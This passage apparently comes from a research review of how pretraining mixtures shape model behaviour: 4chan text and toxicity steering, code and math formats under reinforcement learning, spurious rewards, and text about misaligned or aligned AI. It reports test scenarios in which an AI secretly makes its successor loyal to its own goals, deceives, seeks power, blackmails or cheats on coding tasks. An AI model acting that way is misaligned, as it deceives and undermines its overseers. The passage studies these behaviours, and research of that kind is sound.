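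For comparison, the team tried an earlier method that labels each training passage as toxic or non-toxic and then prompts the model with the non-toxic label. The Toxigen score was 19.0, but the RealToxicityPrompts score was 30.1, hardly better than the clean base model's. Source labels can separate styles, as the experiments with web addresses showed, but in this test they did not help on both sets of prompts.

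### The proposed mechanism

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to a less *entangled* representation of toxicity, meaning one that overlaps less with other features. They expect 4chan text to reduce this overlap, as extra text from a rare source did in their toy network.

Suppose a developer pushes a model's internal state ten units away from toxicity. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, the push also moves the state eight units away from informal speech, and the model may lose its casual style along with its insults. With an overlap of 0.5, that shift is only five units. A clearer representation, with less overlap, therefore lets the developer remove more toxicity with the same loss of casual style.

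Some overlap is unavoidable when a network has more patterns than dimensions. With N patterns in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For the toy network's twelve patterns and four dimensions, this gives √(8/44), or about 0.43. The trained networks averaged about 0.8, far from the best possible arrangement.

Li and colleagues looked for indirect signs of the same effect in the OLMo models. They gave each model 8,960 Toxigen statements that people had rated for toxicity, and trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head. These classifiers were more accurate on average with 25% 4chan text in pretraining, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.67 to 1.18 points. The average gain is small, but the number of highly accurate heads, which are the ones used for steering, also grew.

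Accurate classifiers show that toxicity is easy to read from the model's internal state, but not that it overlaps less with other features. The team measured overlap only in the toy network, so the evidence for the mechanism in a real language model is suggestive at best.

The prompting results support the idea that training on 4chan data changed more than the model's source probabilities. An instruction to be respectful should make 4chan a less likely source for the text that follows. If that were the only effect, the model should at best have become as polite as the clean model given the same instruction. Instead it was less toxic, scoring 24.8 on RealToxicityPrompts compared with the clean model's 31.0. Training on toxic text apparently changed how well the model could use the instruction, as well as how often it imitated 4chan.

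### Why more is not always better

The benefit stopped growing once 4chan text made up 10% to 15% of the mixture.

| 4chan share | Toxigen, supervised fine-tuning | Toxigen, DPO | RealToxicityPrompts, supervised fine-tuning | RealToxicityPrompts, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 25.8 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 13.2 |
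| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 26.4 | 16.0 |

Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Two opposing effects could explain this. Adding 4chan text makes the base model more toxic, so post-training has more toxicity to remove. It also makes toxicity easier to isolate, but that benefit should shrink as the representation becomes clearer, as it did in the toy network. Past some share of 4chan text, the added toxicity would outweigh the benefit.

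Li and colleagues do not test this explanation, and their classifier comparison covers only the mixtures with 0% and 25% toxic text, so it cannot confirm or rule out the explanation. They describe 10% as the best share for a model and dataset of this size and advise developers to find their own by experiment. With two runs per mixture, the differences between 10% and 15% are too small to identify the best share more precisely. Gu and colleagues found that the thresholds for learning facts fell as models grew, so a larger model might need a smaller share of toxic text to represent it clearly.

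The 4chan posts also came from a single political board. They differ from C4 in subject, slang, length and political views as well as in rudeness, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these differences matter. Text from a rude but less political forum might have a different effect. Tice and colleagues, who found a similar reversal with text about misaligned AI, consider their results consistent with the 4chan findings.

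### Differences that preference training reveals

Developers often test a model after supervised fine-tuning to judge whether it is ready for preference training. The 4chan models would have looked almost the same in such a test. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports the same kind of hidden difference in how often models refuse harmful requests.

One experiment used six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on about 49 billion tokens. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen, from a single kind of text. The six kinds were two types of filtered web text, mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and model behaviour, and safety text. The safety text combined harmful requests and unsafe draft answers with critiques or revisions of those drafts. All six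 copies then had the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO on UltraFeedback, the same preference data that Li and colleagues used.

After supervised fine-tuning, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO then made all of them refuse less. Lu and colleagues measured the loss as

E = R(after supervised fine-tuning) − R(after DPO)

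where R is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. The table compares the copy trained on educational web pages with the one trained on safety text, after removing test prompts that also appeared in the sources of the safety text.

| Test | Refusals lost, web text | Refusals lost, safety text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
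| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The average difference varied little across three random seeds (standard deviation 0.9 points). The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection, so the effect depended on the text's content and not just on extra training. Lu and colleagues also trained two further copies on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders, and the safety text protected the model only when it came last. The protection nearly disappeared when the final window was only a few hundredths of a percent of earlier training. The main result held in Pythia-1B, a model from a different family, and the gap between the web and safety copies also appeared when reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task replaced DPO.

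These results make it more plausible that preference training can reverse or widen differences that are nearly invisible beforehand. They do not replicate the 4chan experiment, because the safety text presents harmful material together with criticism of it, while most 4chan posts come without such criticism. Li and colleagues also mixed 4chan text into the general data, so their experiment did not test whether the same posts would have helped more or less at the end of pretraining.

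Refusal also differs from tone, since a model can refuse rudely or comply politely. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten set phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. A separate classifier matched these labels for 97% to 99% of answers and showed a similar gap between the web and safety copies.

### From toxicity to tone

A toxicity score measures only a small part of tone, and not whether a model has become more formal, hesitant, warm or sarcastic. A model could get a lower score by dropping most of its insults and other words that Perspective associates with abuse, yet keep the contemptuous manner of the forum it learned them from. Perspective can also change without notice, since an outside company runs it. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that this makes results hard to reproduce, so scores from different studies cannot safely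 be compared even when the prompts are the same.

Researchers could measure tone better with little extra work. Longpre and colleagues calculated the readability, average word length, variety of vocabulary, use of capitals and sentiment of the documents in the Pile, but reported only toxicity for the text their models wrote. Applying the same measures to continuations from the full model and the model trained without books would show whether books lead a model to write longer sentences or use a wider vocabulary. Because both models continue the same prompts, differences in subject would affect the results less than in a comparison of ordinary documents.

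Such measures might also reveal changes in dialect or social register. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a quality filter like GPT-3's favored a style of language more common in wealthier postal areas, and that its scores did not track factual accuracy or literary acclaim. Other studies they cite found that methods of reducing toxicity, including data filters, can make models worse at predicting text from under-represented communities. A filter could therefore lower a model's toxicity score partly by making the model less familiar with how some people ordinarily write.

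## Experiments on code, mathematics and reasoning style

Developers add code and mathematics to pretraining data partly because they expect the model to reason better, which researchers test by counting correct answers. The claim that such text also changes the model's reasoning style needs separate evidence, because a model's accuracy and its method can change independently.

### Code and correct answers

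In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each and varied the share of code from 0% to 100%. The rest came from SlimPajama, without its GitHub and Stack Exchange documents. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks of reasoning in ordinary language, such as drawing inferences and working out what a pronoun refers to, and on two benchmarks of factual knowledge. The table gives relative changes from the model trained without code.

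| Code share | Reasoning | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | roughly maintained | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

Reasoning scores were best at 25% code, stayed near that level until 75%, and then fell sharply. Knowledge scores fell as soon as code was added, presumably because it replaced text that contains the facts. The best result was a relative gain of only 3.4%, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to 51.7%. Only one model was trained at each share of code, so chance could account for some of the gain.

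The order of the training data seems to have mattered more than the overall share of code. One model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text and 10% code, so code made up 55% of its training. It scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone, while a model trained on half code throughout scored only 3.2% higher. (These figures imply a 5.4% gap between the two models trained with code, but the paper elsewhere gives 2.9%.) The paper's abstract reports a gain of 8.2%, which came from starting with a half-code model and continuing mostly on text, so it doesn't describe a fixed share of code either.

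Code also helped late in training. Aryabumi and colleagues added a final stage of 40 billion tokens with more high-quality text and a falling learning rate. Reasoning scores rose by 3.6% when 20% of that text was code, but did not rise when the stage included no code.

The team also compared the quality of the models' writing on 200 open-ended prompts unrelated to code. Command R+, one of Cohere's models, chose the better of two answers. The model that began with code and the half-code model each beat the text-only model more often than they lost to it, by 6.6 percentage points. If each prompt counts as one independent comparison, that is a difference of about 13 prompts, which chance could easily produce. The judge's preferences also don't show whether code made the answers more concise, more structured or more accurate.

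In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) used models of 374 million parameters to try to separate the effect of adding code from that of removing prose. In one series, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens, of which between 0% and 90% were code. In the other, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens of prose plus varying amounts of code, up to half of the total. They trained five models on each mixture, each from a different random starting point.

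In both series, more code helped with tasks whose answers have a formal structure. In one such task, COGS-vf, a model turns an English sentence into a logical expression. For sentences that use a familiar grammatical structure in a new position, the fitted trend implies a gain of 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code in the fixed-total series, and 16.5 points in the other. Multi-digit arithmetic also improved, but in the fixed-total series performance peaked when code made up 40% to 50% of the text.

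More code made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the element that related words share, recognising implied answers and recalling general knowledge. These losses also appeared when the amount of prose stayed constant, so a reduction in prose cannot fully explain them. In the fixed-total series, code made results more uneven across the multiple-choice tasks of BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tests. The strongest gains were larger than expected by chance, but the average change was not statistically significant.

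Both teams set the share of code in every training mixture themselves, so the mixtures behind their results are known. But these are now older results from small models. The largest had 2.8 billion parameters, and neither team used reinforcement learning. Llama 3's training data was 17% code, which is within the range where Aryabumi and colleagues saw no loss in reasoning, but the best share may differ for a much larger model trained on far more text. Nearly all of these tests count correct answers, which tells us little about how the models reached them.

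### Code as a default format

Training on code could change a model's method simply by making the characters of code more likely. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) proposes this as the reason a small model trained on 65% code tends to produce structured output. To use an external tool, a model has to write a request made up largely of braces, quotation marks, colons and short names, which are common in code and rare in prose. A model trained mostly on code therefore gives them a high probability even after a neutral prompt, while one trained mostly on prose gives them a low probability at every step. This explanation fits the source-inference account.

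The paper also argues that code teaches a model to balance its brackets. But Petty and colleagues found that more code in the pretraining data hardly changed how often their models balanced the parentheses in logical expressions, although it improved the expressions' content. They had trained all the models on examples of the format before the test, which may have removed an earlier difference.

### Three answer formats and one reward

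In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the pretraining mixture can determine how a model solves problems. They pretrained models of 150 million and one billion parameters from scratch, mostly on two collections of mathematical documents plus various combinations of question-and-answer datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs of questions and answers | Form of the answers | Model that wrote the answers |
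|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | code | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | code | Mixtral 8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | prose | Llama 3.1 405B |

Each dataset has its own tags and formatting, so the team could tell which one a generated answer imitated. They mixed the questions and answers into the general text without chat formatting, then counted how often each base model used each dataset's format.

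Next they applied reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*. The model answers questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and a program gives each answer 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then makes the rewarded answers more probable. The reward does not depend on format. Most runs used the PPO algorithm, with a small penalty for moving away from the base model's predictions.

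A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three datasets began by answering in a mix of formats. Within one pass through the questions, it was writing almost entirely in the TinyGSM style, and its accuracy rose most during that switch. Its answers also became less varied. By the end, a single attempt was right more often than before, but the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right had fallen slightly. With a penalty ten times as strong, the model still wrote some answers in prose, and its single-attempt accuracy was about the same. Zhao and colleagues saw one format take over in every mixture they tested.

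A simplified calculation shows why this tends to happen. Suppose that in each round the model keeps only its correct answers and learns to use the formats in the proportions found among them. If sᵢ is the share of answers in format i and aᵢ is their accuracy, then

sᵢ ← sᵢaᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼaⱼ

In a simplified example that ignores all other formats, 62% of the answers start in one format and 28% in another. If the more common format is right 20% of the time and the rarer one 40%, the ratio of the first to the second halves every round, from 2.2 to 1.1 to 0.55. After five rounds, the initially rarer format supplies about 94% of the answers.

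The accuracies in this example are invented, but the starting shares come from one of the 150-million-parameter models, which was trained on TinyGSM and four passes through OpenMathInstruct1. At first, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% were in the TinyGSM style, but the TinyGSM style eventually became dominant.

Zhao and colleagues also tried *expert iteration*, which trains a model on its own correct answers and is close to the method in the calculation. It shifted the model only mildly towards one format. They attribute this to restarting from the original base model in every round, which prevents the changes from accumulating.

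### Which format wins

Zhao and colleagues then doubled the passes through OpenMathInstruct1 from four to eight, which raised its share of the question-and-answer pairs from 37% to 54%. The new base model used the formats in similar proportions to the old one, and its TinyGSM-style answers were still more accurate. The simple calculation would therefore have predicted that the TinyGSM style would win, but this time reinforcement learning led the model to write almost only in the OpenMathInstruct1 style. It ended up less accurate than the model with four passes, and got worse near the end of training.

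This comparison is strong evidence that a domain's weight can affect reasoning style. The effect was nearly invisible before reinforcement learning, so a developer comparing the two base models' answers would have had little reason to expect different styles later. Lu and colleagues similarly found that the influence of safety text on refusals appeared only after preference training. But the comparison covers only one pair of mixtures, and in most runs the format that was most accurate after pretraining did become dominant.

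The dominant format also depended on model size. A one-billion-parameter model trained on all three datasets came to answer in prose, although prose had been its least common format and less accurate than the TinyGSM style. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to reach correct answers in prose, while the smaller one relied on simpler, more predictable code. Prose may also have started behind but improved faster during training. Whatever the cause, researchers who use a small proxy model to predict a larger model's reasoning style can get it wrong, even when both models train on the same mixture.

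Reinforcement learning also changed finer details of the output. In one run, a model pretrained only on TinyGSM increasingly copied the question into the description at the top of its program, left out other comments and settled on one kind of quotation mark. These are conventions of the dataset, and none of them earns a reward in itself.

The mixture also affected ability. Before reinforcement learning, a one-billion-parameter model with TinyGSM as its only question-and-answer data solved 4.8% of MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. A model also trained on OpenMathInstruct2 solved 33.4%. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 9.6% and 43.6%, much smaller gains than the difference made by the pretraining data. OpenMathInstruct2 contains problems derived from the training portion of the same benchmark, which probably explains much of its advantage.

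The mixtures in these experiments are fully known, but the datasets differ in more than format. Different models wrote their answers, and both OpenMathInstruct collections include harder problems than TinyGSM. The pretraining text was also all mathematical, so the results do not show how books or forums would affect whether a model answers in code or prose.

### Checking and backtracking

A model's reasoning style includes whether it answers in code or prose, which is easy to see. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examines four habits that can occur in either: checking intermediate results, backtracking when an approach fails, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal.

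They applied reinforcement learning to two base models of three billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished with an accuracy of about 60% and Llama 30%.

GPT-4o mini identified the four habits in the models' answers. Qwen showed all of them more often than Llama before training, and its improvement coincided with more checking and backtracking. Llama did little checking or backtracking throughout. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one solution after another until it found the right one, so a count of phrases such as "let's verify" would have missed this checking.

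Qwen's pretraining mixture is unknown and the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the mixture caused Qwen's habits. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried to give Llama the same habits by first training it on puzzle solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display those habits. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level, even when all the example solutions were wrong. Examples with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough.

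Another of their experiments comes closer to changing a pretraining mixture. The team found that checking and backtracking were rare even in 200,000 documents from mathematical web collections. They then sorted pages from one of these collections, OpenWebMath, into a set that showed the four habits and a control set that showed very little of them. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each. The team then trained Llama on one set or the other through *continued pretraining*, which is further next-token training of a finished model.

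After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the habit-rich pages performed about as well as Qwen and kept checking and backtracking. The control model improved only a little. The two sets of pages had the same size and format, and the same model had rewritten both, so these factors can't explain the difference. The original pages may still have differed in topic or difficulty.

Olmo 3's midtraining mixture is about 12,000 times as large as the added text. Placing the added text at the end of training may have increased its influence, as it did for the safety text in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The composition is known only for the added text, not for the original pretraining data. The study also does not show what effect the same pages would have if they were scattered through trillions of other tokens.

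The task used for reinforcement learning also influenced which habits lasted. When Llama's example solutions showed all four habits, reinforcement learning on Countdown strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoal-setting and working backwards. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks, such as programming or creative writing, to favour other habits.

### Qwen's habit of writing code

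Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, also has a distinctive habit of writing Python in its answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that it did this in about 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it had no way to run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it used Python and 28.0% when it did not.

The researchers trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, and replaced the usual reward with progressively less informative ones.

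| What earned the reward | Change in MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| Chance alone | +21.4 points |
| Putting the answer in the required box | +13.8 points |

With the uninformative rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% or more. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained nothing from these rewards or got worse. Prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B to use code, or rewarding it for doing so, also raised its accuracy. This makes it less likely that the model was simply using code on easier questions.

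However, the switch to code explains only part of the gain. With code in 65% of answers, the two accuracies combine to 49.4%, which matches the model's score before training. If both accuracies had stayed the same while code rose to 90% of answers, the score would have been 57.6%, a gain of about eight points, compared with the 21 that random rewards produced. The model must also have become more accurate within at least one of the two styles.

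Random rewards favour no particular answer, so it is surprising that they have any consistent effect. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the way GRPO limits changes to a token's probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, illustrate the mechanism with a limit of 20% of the token's probability in either direction. For a token with a probability of 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and training under random rewards pushes the probability back whenever it crosses one of them. For a token with a probability of 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which it cannot reach. Only the upward push from the lower limit remains, so tokens that were already very likely tend to become more likely.

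This explains how reinforcement learning can strengthen a common habit without useful feedback, but not where the habit came from. Shao and colleagues conjecture from the models' behaviour that models in the same family respond alike because they share similar pretraining data. Alibaba has not released the synthetic mathematics and code it used for Qwen, so outsiders cannot check how heavily each source was weighted, or trace the model's answers to code documents as researchers have done with other models. A high overall weight for code is only one possible cause of Qwen's habit of answering in code. *Echo Chamber* shows that a model can learn to do this from question-and-answer pairs written that way, and Qwen's training text may have included a modest number of them.

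### The contamination objection

Wu and colleagues offer another explanation for the gains from random rewards, which is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also found the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

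To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and used them for reinforcement learning. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding the worst answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that random rewards on MATH-500 help the model recall memorised answers, and they reject the idea that the gains come from more code-style reasoning.

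Some of the apparent gain may have even less to do with reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower with the official chat format than without it. Much of the improvement that reinforcement learning appeared to produce came from the model getting used to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection, arguing that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat its base model given a few worked examples in the prompt.

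Shao and colleagues' own results also fit the memorisation account. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points. The 2025 questions were written too late to appear in the model's training data, and on those, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Later papers have not settled the dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards using training questions from datasets that Alibaba does not list among Qwen2.5-Math's sources. The model is therefore less likely to have seen those questions already, but the list may be incomplete, and the model could still have memorised the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links certain layers of the network to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. In these tests, it counts a question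 as leaked if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, which assumes part of what is in dispute.

Contamination casts serious doubt on the accuracy gains but less on the claim about style. The generated problems are a poor test of whether writing code helps, because a model that can't run its program still has to do the arithmetic itself. Wu and colleagues found valid Python in some of Qwen's correct answers to incomplete problems, so the model may have memorised solutions in that form. If so, it might prefer code only on familiar questions. Researchers could test this by counting how often it writes code when answering new word problems, before and after training with random rewards.

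The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a routine control in reinforcement learning experiments. Applying them to the models in *Echo Chamber*, whose pretraining mixtures are known, would test the proposed mechanism, that random rewards mainly strengthen what a model already does most. With correct rewards, the TinyGSM style took over from a starting share of 28%. If the mechanism is right, random rewards should instead favor the OpenMathInstruct1 style, which started at 62%.

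## Experiments with text about AI systems

Text about AI might affect a model's values more directly than other sources, because developers tell the finished assistant that it is an AI. The web has a lot of this text, from science fiction to technical papers on how models might deceive their trainers. If the AI systems in it mostly behave badly, a model that infers from its prompt that it is continuing text about an AI may predict that the AI will behave badly. Tice and colleagues call this *self-fulfilling misalignment* and designed their pretraining experiment to test it.

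### Four models and a two-option test

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining text included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the test's format.

The first model received this text unfiltered. For the second, the team removed documents about AI and repeated other documents to replace them. The third and fourth received the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. In the third model's documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation takes a harmful action. In the fourth model's documents, the AI takes the acceptable action, with an explanation of why it avoided the alternative.

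The test has 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The *misalignment rate* is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the action labelled misaligned in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the scenarios from articles, essays and podcasts on AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The team generated synthetic documents to match only the first group.

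The last two columns of the table show the same models after identical post-training, when told that they are helpful, honest and harmless AI assistants.

| Training text | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, post-trained | Textbook questions, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
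| 1% misaligned AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| 1% aligned AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Adding good examples lowered the rate far more than removing existing text about AI did. The team trained only one model per condition, at about $35,000 each, so it could not measure how much results would vary between identical runs. The standard errors, about two points or less, reflect only changes in prompt wording and option order.

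The filter removed more than portrayals of AI. It dropped any document containing a term such as "OpenAI" or "transformer", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including many pages on software, biology and military affairs, and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. The difference between the first two models could therefore come partly from the loss of technical and scientific writing.

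### What a rate near 50% means

A model that chooses at random between two options has a misalignment rate of 50%. So does a model that always picks the first option, because the team presented every question in both orders. The unfiltered model's rate of 45% could therefore mean that it has bad values or that it has hardly any preference.

Subtracting the misaligned choices from the aligned ones makes this easier to see. If r is the misalignment rate, the net preference for the aligned action is

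(1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r

On the article questions, this gives about 11 points for the unfiltered model, 38 for the filtered one and 82 for the one with aligned documents. The model with misaligned documents scores about −2, which is almost no preference either way. Tice and colleagues also found that the order of the options influenced the unfiltered model most, as one would expect if it often had little preference between them.

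Two checks support the test. GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The rate of misaligned choices also rose sharply in models made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning on harmful advice. These checks show that the labels are clear and that the test responds to real changes in behaviour, but not that a small base model scoring 45% has a settled disposition.

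Models that received the synthetic documents later in training provide a better answer to the objection. One pair received 500 million tokens of these documents, less than 0.1% of all the training text, and only during midtraining. Another pair received the same amount after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary midtraining text.

| When the documents were added | Misaligned, base model | Misaligned, post-trained | Aligned, base model | Aligned, post-trained |
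|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| After midtraining | 73.5% | 42.6% | 0.9% | 9.4% |

These rates are for the article questions, with the same system prompt before and after post-training. The two base models chose the misaligned action 67% and 74% of the time, well above chance, so the documents can create a real preference for it. On the textbook questions, the same models scored 60% and 68%. Synthetic text had a larger effect on base models when it was added late in training, even with a tenth as much of it, as with the safety text of Lu and colleagues.

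### How close the documents are to the questions

For each article question, the fourth model's training text held an average of 2,815 documents, or roughly two million tokens, about an AI in a similar situation. The textbook questions are meant to test whether the model learned something more general, and the fall from 40% to 6% is impressive. But a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both cover risks such as deception and power-seeking. A model could do well on both by learning that an AI defers to its developers when the two options conflict.

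The team also tried fiction. One set of stories added kind AI characters to public-domain books, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. It held 881 million tokens, more than the scenario documents used in midtraining. The other set, with 346 million tokens, followed a virtuous character named by a special token, and the team then told the model that it was that character. Both sets worked much less well than the scenario documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that most of a story's text is plot and setting, and that a model of this size may not be able to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision. They acknowledge that the scenario documents may have worked better mainly because they resembled the test.

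In an online discussion of an early draft, one reader proposed fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on the same documents, to test whether their content mattered more than when they appeared in training. Another warned that a model with no knowledge of misaligned AI would have less context for judging its own mistakes in later training. The team replied that it did not expect to recommend filtering. A third reader thought the method might hide early signs of misalignment without preventing serious misalignment, because an AI with goals of its own would have reasons to seek power whatever its training data contained. A multiple-choice test of a small model cannot settle that objection, and the team says its results measure propensities in simplified scenarios.

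### What post-training changed

Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then DPO. It lowered the unfiltered model's rate on the article questions from 45% to 34%, compared with 9% for the model given aligned documents throughout. This gap of about 25 points is the main evidence that the effect of pretraining text can last through post-training.

The safety training in the conversations was mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests, while the test covers deception and loss of control. Tice and colleagues accept that this mismatch makes it hard to compare post-training with their method. Other training can also produce low rates. With the same system prompt, two finished models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, scored 7.7% and 13.3%, although neither was trained on the team's documents. These models differ from the others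 in many ways, so the comparison shows only that a model can score well on this test without those documents.

As mentioned earlier, the model given misaligned documents throughout finished below the unfiltered one, but the two models given them late finished above it, at about 42%. More exposure to bad examples therefore did not reliably make post-training work better. In the model given the documents throughout, the rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while its training data still contained misaligned documents at the same frequency. The team found no explanation for this drop, so the model's lower final rate is a poor basis for a general rule.

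Further fine-tuning on Python and multiple-choice questions did not make the models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour, although the early draft had reported that it did. But the aligned documents did not protect the models against more harmful training. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all four models gave broadly misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

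### Personality and capability

Tice and colleagues tested for wider effects with TRAIT, a set of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions that measure personality traits. Before post-training, the model trained with aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered model and the one trained with misaligned documents. The models hardly differed on the "Big Five" traits, such as openness and agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the differences. A 1% share of text about high-stakes decisions seems to have changed how the model makes such decisions without changing its personality.

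The filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered model on the negative traits. The team attributes this to a lack of information about how an AI should behave, which pushed the model's answers towards chance. But on the misalignment questions, the filtered model's answers moved further from chance, towards the aligned action. A lack of information about AI may affect the two tests differently, but the team does not explain why.

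Across seven benchmarks, the three models given aligned documents scored slightly lower on average (45% to 47%) than the post-trained unfiltered model (49%). The largest drops came when the documents were present throughout. The score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74%, and the score on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, fell from 66% to 55%. Misaligned documents throughout lowered the PIQA score by about as much, so the good behaviour in the aligned documents is unlikely to be the cause. The synthetic text may have displaced useful text, or the runs may differ by chance.

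### OpenAI's larger test

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, a second on 340 million tokens of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

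On the two-option questions, the copy with aligned documents did best and the one with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The differences mostly disappeared in tests that looked less like the documents. OpenAI ran seven tests of chat behaviour, including one that used real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tended to draw out deception. The copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the copy trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of difficult decisions about human well-being. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems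 it could pass only by cheating, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

In the chat tests, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. If so, portrayals of AI do more than give a model examples to copy. The company notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the effects of documents placed earlier in pretraining might last better. Even so, OpenAI's test is more demanding than that of Tice and colleagues, because it used a larger model and more realistic tasks, and included reinforcement learning, which theirs did not.

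### Compassion for animals

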